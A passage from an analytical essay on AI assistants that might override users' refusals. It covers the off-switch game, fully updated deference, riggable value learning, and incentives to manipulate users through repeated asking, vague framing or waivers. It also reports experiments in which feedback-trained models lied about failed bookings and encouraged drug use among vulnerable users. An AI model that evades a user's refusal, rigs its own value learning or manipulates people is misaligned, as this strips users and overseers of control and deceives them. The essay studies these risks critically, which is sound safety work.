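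The test could help Ana's assistant with orders like "one dinner a month", but it is almost useless for plain refusals. When the only options are "yes" and "no" and the model can tell them apart at all, some set of weights will explain either answer, so every refusal would pass the test even if the model left out most of what Ana cares about. A trial period of small requests about coffee and reminders would have a similar weakness, because it might never involve the features that matter when the assistant considers changing her.

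### What a wrong noise level costs

If an assistant does rely on its prior, the loss from a wrong β depends on the direction of the error. Suppose Ana's true β is 5 and the assistant assumes 10. It overrides her, and she loses an average of 4.3 per overridden refusal. If her true β is 10 and the assistant assumes 5, it complies and she forgoes 2.0, less than half as much.

An assistant that can't tell which β is right should take both possible errors into account. If it considers the two values equally likely before Ana speaks, her refusal makes 10 somewhat more likely, because a noisier Ana refuses more often (33% of the time instead of 21%). Steering her is then worth −0.4 on average, so the assistant should comply. Overriding her would be the better choice only if the assistant had been at least 58% confident beforehand that β was 10.

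This asymmetry doesn't always favour compliance. With a prior of 0.93 instead of 0.90, overriding Ana when β is 5 loses only 1.5, while complying when β is 10 forgoes 4.1. A small change in the prior, which Ana also never sees, reverses the conclusion. Uncertainty about β is therefore a reason for caution in some cases, but not a general argument for following refusals.

### Changes that cannot be undone

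A better general argument for complying is that the assistant can usually make a change later if it waits, but may not be able to undo one it has already made. The calculations so far have assumed that the assistant steers Ana now or never.

After Ana refuses, the assistant that assumes a β of 10 puts the probability that the change is good at 0.73, and steering her now is worth +2.0. Suppose it could instead wait a year, which would reduce the benefit from 10 to 9, and would by then know whether the change was good, perhaps because Ana had tried a few dinners of her own accord. It would then steer her only if the change was good, so waiting is worth 0.73 × 9, or +6.6. This is much better than steering her now, even though the evidence already favours overriding her refusal.

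Waiting is better as long as the assistant has more than about a 14% chance of learning the answer during the year, assuming it steers her at the end if it hasn't.

The result depends on the change being permanent. If the assistant could detect and reverse a bad change for a total loss of 2 instead of 20, steering her at once would be worth 0.73 × 10 − 0.27 × 2, or +6.8, slightly more than waiting. This is why it can be reasonable to try a new calendar layout on someone without much thought.

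A change to Ana herself is much harder to reverse. As with Bob, the assistant can't use her later approval to judge whether the steering was a mistake. Even if it concluded that it was, the new Ana might refuse to be changed back, and the assistant would then have to override a second refusal to reverse the change.

The effects of waiting can be irreversible too. If Ana's father has only a year to live and the assistant leaves her alone for that year, she can't choose later to spend it with him. Someone who smokes for another ten years can't undo the smoking either. But in such cases the assistant can usually tell the person what they stand to lose and by when, which it can't do if it only has a general belief that Ana would be happier with company.

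The argument from irreversibility also justifies only a delay. An assistant that complies with a refusal because it expects to learn more has a reason to go ahead once it has learned enough.

### Fully updated deference

This is an instance of a more general problem, known as the problem of fully updated deference. A system that defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want has a reason to defer only while they can give it new information. It loses that reason once it has taken account of all the evidence it can get.

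Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this in their conclusion. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn about U from them and then decide for itself.

For Ana's assistant, a binding answer from her at β = 5 is worth +7.9. Suppose it could instead learn the true value of U by watching her for a year, with no loss from doing so. It would then steer her only if the change was good, and that policy is worth +9, so by its own calculation it does better if it never lets her answer bind it. If the year's observations convince it that the change is worth +10, it will expect her to refuse 12% of the time and will regard any such refusal as a slip. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid a binding refusal now, while it is still uncertain.

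If the assistant learns the truth, Ana no longer gets to decide, but by this measure she is no worse off. The danger is that it becomes confident in something false. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It consults people because it doesn't know the colour. Once they tell it "red", it makes red paperclips and has no further use for people. Similarly, an assistant might be uncertain only about which kind of company Ana would enjoy. It would ask her many questions and pay close attention to the answers, but it could not learn from any of them that she wanted to be left alone.

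The essay led to an exchange between Yudkowsky, whose organisation had raised the problem, and Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors. Russell objected that the AI in such examples is completely certain of something false, which can happen only if its designers gave every better hypothesis a probability of zero. With a sensible prior, it would stay uncertain, act cautiously and ask permission. He saw no problem with an AI that merely keeps observing, as long as this is guaranteed to be harmless. If it isn't, the AI has a reason to ask before observing too. He added that an AI whose estimate was very slightly off would probably still do far better for people than they could unaided.

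Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. The assistant that watched Ana's words and searches for years is an example. More of the same data could not show it whether her words or her searches were biased, and it might override her while still quite unsure whether the change was good. Yudkowsky also expects that any rule for learning human values we can currently write down would settle on something far from those values.

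According to the essay, they mainly disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct. Defenders of the uncertainty approach have developed Russell's side into a fuller reply. Suppose the person's true values are among the hypotheses the system considers, and its probabilities are accurate. When such a system declines to be switched off because it expects to do better by continuing, it is right on average. If it is wrong, the fault lies in its prior or in how well it reasons about evidence. Such a fault would threaten almost any design, so on this view fully updated deference isn't a separate objection to the uncertainty approach.

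Critics answer that this concedes their point. Deference was attractive because it seemed to let people stop a system whose designers had failed to describe human values correctly. If uncertainty keeps people safe only when the system's method of learning would eventually reach the right values, the designers still have to find such a method, and the off switch doesn't protect people if they fail. Designers who had one could also let the system learn first and examine the results before giving it any power.

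The critics seem right about what uncertainty can guarantee, but for a calendar assistant the next few years may matter more than the eventual outcome. The assistant has little data about Ana, and she knows a great deal that it doesn't, so an accurate estimate of its own ignorance would often lead it to comply. But its compliance would depend on that estimate, and if its model of her preferences omits something she cares about, it has no reliable way to detect the omission.

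A constraint avoids this dependence, and so does a presumption that only a fixed list of conditions can override. Under either, nothing the assistant concludes about what would be good for Ana can restore the refused option.

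## How each design can invite manipulation

A refusal can bind the assistant only once Ana has made it. The assistant can influence whether she refuses and, if she does, whether she later takes the refusal back. If doing so would improve its results by its own measure, it has an influence incentive. It can act on that incentive without planning to, because training on results favours whatever behaviour improves them.

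### What the assistant gains under each design

Suppose a constrained assistant obeys Ana's refusals but learns nothing from them. With β at 5, it expects her to refuse 21% of the time, and it believes that every refusal loses a benefit of 7. It expects 0.79 × 7 ≈ 5.5 if she can refuse and 7 if she can't. It could gain the difference by hiding the setting, raising the subject while she is busy, changing her routine too gradually for her to notice, or getting her to sign a blanket waiver on the day she installs it.

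An assistant that also learns from her answers expects a payoff of 7.9 if she may speak, as in the off-switch game. It prefers to hear from her unless β is above about 7.5.

Even at β = 5, the learning assistant has a reason to ask Ana again after she refuses. If her errors are independent each time, she would agree the second time with probability 0.47, and her agreement would usually be right, so asking again is worth +4.4. After a second refusal, asking again is worth +0.7, and after a third the assistant would stop. The assistant that learns nothing would never stop asking, and over ten questions it would get her agreement to a bad change about 17% of the time, compared with 2% for a single question.

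Under a presumption, the assistant gains by finding or creating a defeater, such as a factual mistake. A defeater that lets it ask one more question is worth the same 4.4 points. The assistant could create one without lying to Ana, by describing the dinners vaguely so that any refusal rests partly on a misunderstanding, and saving the clarification until after she refuses.

A weighing assistant can override Ana's refusal when its estimate is high enough, so it doesn't need a waiver or a defeater. It gains by influencing the evidence behind that estimate or by influencing Ana herself. Suppose it measures success by whether she approves of the change afterwards. If it can turn her into someone who would approve either way, the possible −20 becomes another +10, and the expected value of steering her rises from +7 to +10.

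### Conservation of expected evidence

Shaping the evidence is harder than it sounds for an assistant that reasons correctly. With β at 5, the probability that the change is good falls from 0.9 to 0.52 if Ana refuses and rises to 0.998 if she consents. She refuses with probability 0.205 and consents with probability 0.795, so the average of the two results is

0.205 × 0.522 + 0.795 × 0.998 = 0.9

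This is the probability the assistant started with. For any hypothesis h and any observation that will turn out to be either o or not-o,

P(h | o)P(o) + P(h | not-o)P(not-o) = P(h)

The two terms on the left are the probabilities of "h and o" and "h and not-o", which add up to the probability of h. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) calls this equality conservation of expected evidence. An assistant that expected Ana's answer to raise its confidence on average should already have raised it.

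Suppose the assistant words its question so that Ana is half as likely to refuse, whether the change is good or bad. She now consents 90% of the time. If the assistant allows for its wording, her consent is weaker evidence and raises the probability that the change is good only to 0.943, so the average after asking is still 0.9. If it keeps using the old formula, each consent raises the probability to 0.998, and the average is 0.95. The leading question has then made the assistant more confident on average. A sound Bayesian learner can't raise its average confidence this way, but to be sound here it needs an accurate model of how it affects what Ana says.

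Conservation also fixes only the average of the assistant's later belief, so it doesn't stop the assistant from choosing which tests to run. In an earlier example, the assistant's belief after Ana refused was 0.92, just short of a threshold of 0.95. Suppose it then runs a test that all good changes and 63% of bad ones pass. This poor test would still take the assistant's belief over the threshold 97% of the time. Someone other than the assistant should therefore choose the tests, or at least settle them before anyone asks Ana anything.

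### Learning processes that an agent can rig

Armstrong shows how easily a system that learns values can lose this protection. In his example, an agent is undecided between two theories of what is good, one that values cakes and one that values deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask a person which theory is right, and it has already worked out that the answer would be "cake".

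If the agent asks, it will care only about cakes, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided, cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it doesn't ask. The fault is that its values change only when it hears the answer, even though it already knows what the answer will be. An assistant that updates only on refusals in its log would have the same fault. If it guessed from Ana's mood that she was about to refuse, it could put off the conversation.

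One repair is to require that no action change the expected probability of any theory of value. Armstrong finds this isn't enough. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to produce, and a reliable source is about to tell it that the right option is the harder one. Cake and death remain equally likely to be right, so the requirement is met. But the agent's expected score falls from 1.5 to 1, because it can no longer make three of whichever is easier and count each at half value, so it would prefer not to listen. Ana's assistant could likewise want to avoid hearing "the changes you find easiest to make in me are the ones I would hate most".

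Armstrong therefore requires expected values to stay the same given any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

Here C(u) means that u is the correct theory of value, and a is any action the agent might take. He concedes that nobody knows how to build such an agent in general and that the condition may be too strong to be useful. Without this condition, a capable agent has many ways to get the answers it prefers. It could ask people when they are tired, choose whom to ask, use ambiguous words or, at the extreme, take over the channel and answer its own questions.

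*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) classifies learning processes on this basis. In one example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever the parent answers. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. The process is riggable because the agent's actions change the values it expects to end up with.

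If the parents always agree, the answer is a fact the child can only discover, and the process is uninfluenceable. In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, so the child can't expect to do better by asking one rather than the other. Yet whenever the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still determines the career. Armstrong and colleagues call this process unriggable but influenceable, and they show that it can go badly wrong with the example of a chess program that learns from a coin flip which side it should want to win. Before the flip, the program can reverse the meaning of the result, so that it will always want its opponent to win. Each side is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, and the program takes the option because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

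They also trained simple agents in a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step cost 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the standard agent learned not to ask. Still undecided, it took the money, which it valued at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The true result was −0.1 by the values either parent would have given it. When the mother would have said "banker", the agent walked over to ask her and scored 9.5, although it could have gone straight to the money for 9.9.

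Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. For example, if Ana's refusal binds the assistant because she made it, the assistant can gain by affecting whether she speaks. Treating the refusal purely as evidence about a fixed fact would remove this opportunity, but it would also remove her authority to decide.

### The earlier self or the later one

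So far the fact in question, U, has stayed fixed. When the assistant can change Ana's preferences, someone also has to decide which of her preferences count. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant's training rewarded her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would then be sincerely content when she cancels the instruction, though her earlier self would be horrified.

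Their eight objectives differ over which Alice does the scoring.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Alice at each moment | Changing her, if her later selves will give high enough scores |
| Final reward | Alice at the end, looking back | Any change that she ends up approving of |
| Initial reward | Alice at the start | Holding her to her first wishes after she has changed |
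| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have become without the system | Influence that those selves favour, but no improvement on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Alice at each moment | Only actions that leave the course of her preferences as it would have been, which may mean doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Alice now, one step ahead | Influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer selects, such as an idealised one | Whatever that self ranks highest |
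| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | Every self she could become | Only changes that none of these selves rates below inaction |

Satisfying a person's earlier self can require changing the person, even though initial reward looks like the natural choice for someone who says "leave me as I am". Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life, which he then hates, and keeps him there. Initial reward also doesn't allow for a sincere change of mind, as Bob's case showed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a 2026 paper, makes a similar criticism of personalised assistants, which target a user's current inferred preferences and don't allow for later changes in the user or in society.

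If Alice's refusal is a constraint that she can withdraw, the assistant must follow it until she does. This seems right when she changes her mind on her own, but it also gives the assistant a reason to get her to change it.

Carroll and colleagues find that making the assistant plan only a short way ahead removes some incentives to manipulate and creates others. They prove, for a simple class of cases with two possible sets of preferences, that an assistant maximising real-time reward will change a person's preferences if the changed person would give higher average scores and the assistant's horizon is long enough. A short horizon prevents this gradual manipulation, but it also makes the assistant ignore delayed harm, which is why a myopic recommender shows clickbait even though users later lose trust in it.

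### Experiments with user feedback

Researchers have observed some of these incentives take effect in language models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions.

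Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the booking tool failed, and users tended to react badly when told. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to make users doubt whether they wanted the trip. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence among users who would reward it for doing so. It learned this even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, and it behaved properly with the rest.

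The remedies only partly worked. Mixing safety data into the training did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the total. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lying, but the model talked users out of booking instead. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

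When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They acknowledge that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of any assistant that justifies overriding Ana by saying it would be good for her, since training can produce that justification for whatever behaviour it rewards.

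The most direct follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), trained 11 models ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of three of these settings. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable, and the researchers measured how much worse each model treated them than the other users.

In the therapy setting, larger models exploited vulnerable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In the advice and political settings, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to details of the settings, such as whether the prompt cast the model as a therapist and whether the model had to infer the user's weakness from their writing style. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would exploit people. A test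 for flattery did in the advice setting, where the model had to work out what the user wanted to hear.

Their training method reinforced only responses that a model already tended to give to a given prompt, which preserved some of its earlier safety training. Williams and colleagues instead picked the best- and worst-rated conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful response could have more influence. The choice of method may therefore matter as much as the choice of model. Both experiments used simulated users and models that are now old and small, and neither included a user who had told the model not to influence them.

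*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied real people in the United States, Britain and India making decisions about public policy, finance and health. It measured a model's tendency to use manipulative tactics separately from the effect on what participants believed and did. A test of refusals would need both measures, because an assistant might pressure Ana every day without success, or say one thing that makes her give up a refusal she had held for years.

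### When someone else is behind the refusal

Other people can also manipulate someone into refusing, and the hard constraint design gives that refusal the most protection. Suppose a fraudster on the telephone persuades a man to tell his assistant, "Stop warning me about payments." The refusal is authentic because the man means it, but it rests on a lie. An assistant that treats the refusal as a hard constraint stops warning him. One that treats it as a defeasible presumption may correct him once, and one that weighs it as evidence may keep warning him.

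The same is true of coercion. If Ana's partner makes her turn down every invitation, an AI that treats her refusals as a hard constraint enforces the isolation for the partner. Under the presumption procedure, the AI refers cases of suspected duress to someone Ana named in advance, which helps unless she named her partner.

The hard constraint may not apply to forged refusals, since Ana never made them, but an assistant that can't detect the forgery will obey them anyway. A weighing assistant can allow for the possibility of forgery. Suppose someone with access to Ana's account might send a refusal in her name regardless of what would be good for her. With β at 5, the assistant starts overriding refusals if it puts the chance of this above about 11% before the message arrives. Someone could therefore weaken Ana's real refusals by sending a few obvious fakes to raise the assistant's estimate.

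A forged withdrawal is usually more dangerous than a forged refusal. By the assistant's figures, a forged refusal denies Ana a benefit of at most 10, while a forged withdrawal could cause her a loss of 20. It therefore makes sense to accept a refusal from anyone who seems to be Ana and to require stronger proof for a withdrawal. But if she loses her phone, she may be unable to cancel a refusal she no longer wants.

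Strangers can influence the assistant without access to Ana's account. *LLM Hypnosis*, a 2025 paper, examines how ordinary users who can only rate a model's outputs might insert false knowledge into the model that everyone uses. If a company estimates its assistant's assumptions from pooled feedback, a group of users could teach it that people who say "leave me as I am" tend to be glad of company later. With β at 5, raising the prior from 0.90 to just above 0.94 is enough to make a weighing assistant override Ana. A fixed constraint would still bind, but corrupted feedback could change which acts the assistant thinks the constraint covers.

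### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to pay the assistant the same whether or not Ana refuses. Armstrong works out such a payment for an agent that switches from one set of values, u, to another, v. After the switch, the agent scores

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

plus a constant. The middle term cancels what it expects to gain under the new values, and the last term restores what it would have expected under the old ones. It therefore has no reason to cause the switch or prevent it. A similar payment would give Ana's assistant 7 in either case and remove the 1.4 points it gains from her silence.

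But an indifferent assistant has no reason to keep the refusal button working, and might let it break if repairing it took any effort. It wouldn't ask Ana anything either. Armstrong accepts that designers would have to add other safeguards, and that such an agent would give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

A second remedy makes learning uninfluenceable by having the agent learn from a hypothetical answer. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a goal written in an envelope. If the goal is what someone wrote there an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. If the goal is what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own message. Ana's assistant could try to follow what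 she would have told a neutral person before she installed it.

This remedy needs a precise definition of the hypothetical question, and the answer may depend on the wording. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people are more favourable to a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. The remedy also treats what Ana actually says only as evidence of what she would have said. If she has thought the matter over since then and refuses for a new reason, the assistant could disregard her refusal.

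Designers could instead accept some influence and limit it. *Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting how far a system may set a person's short-term wants against their longer-term commitments. It would also cap the regret the person feels at the end about how their life has gone. The cap on regret is weak on its own, since a successfully manipulated person feels no regret. The limit on conflict might catch an assistant that exploited Ana's loneliness against her wish for independence, but not one that changed both. Any allowance above zero also permits some of the influence she refused.

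The least ambitious remedies change the procedure. A company can avoid rewarding its assistant for consent or later approval, fix the wording of the question, limit how often the assistant asks, and have someone else handle the evidence for a defeater. The company then loses free data and some useful personalisation, and Ana gets explanations less suited to her. An auditor would also need a record of what the assistant showed Ana in the weeks before she answered, to check that it hadn't tried to influence her answer, and she may find that record harder to accept than the dinners.
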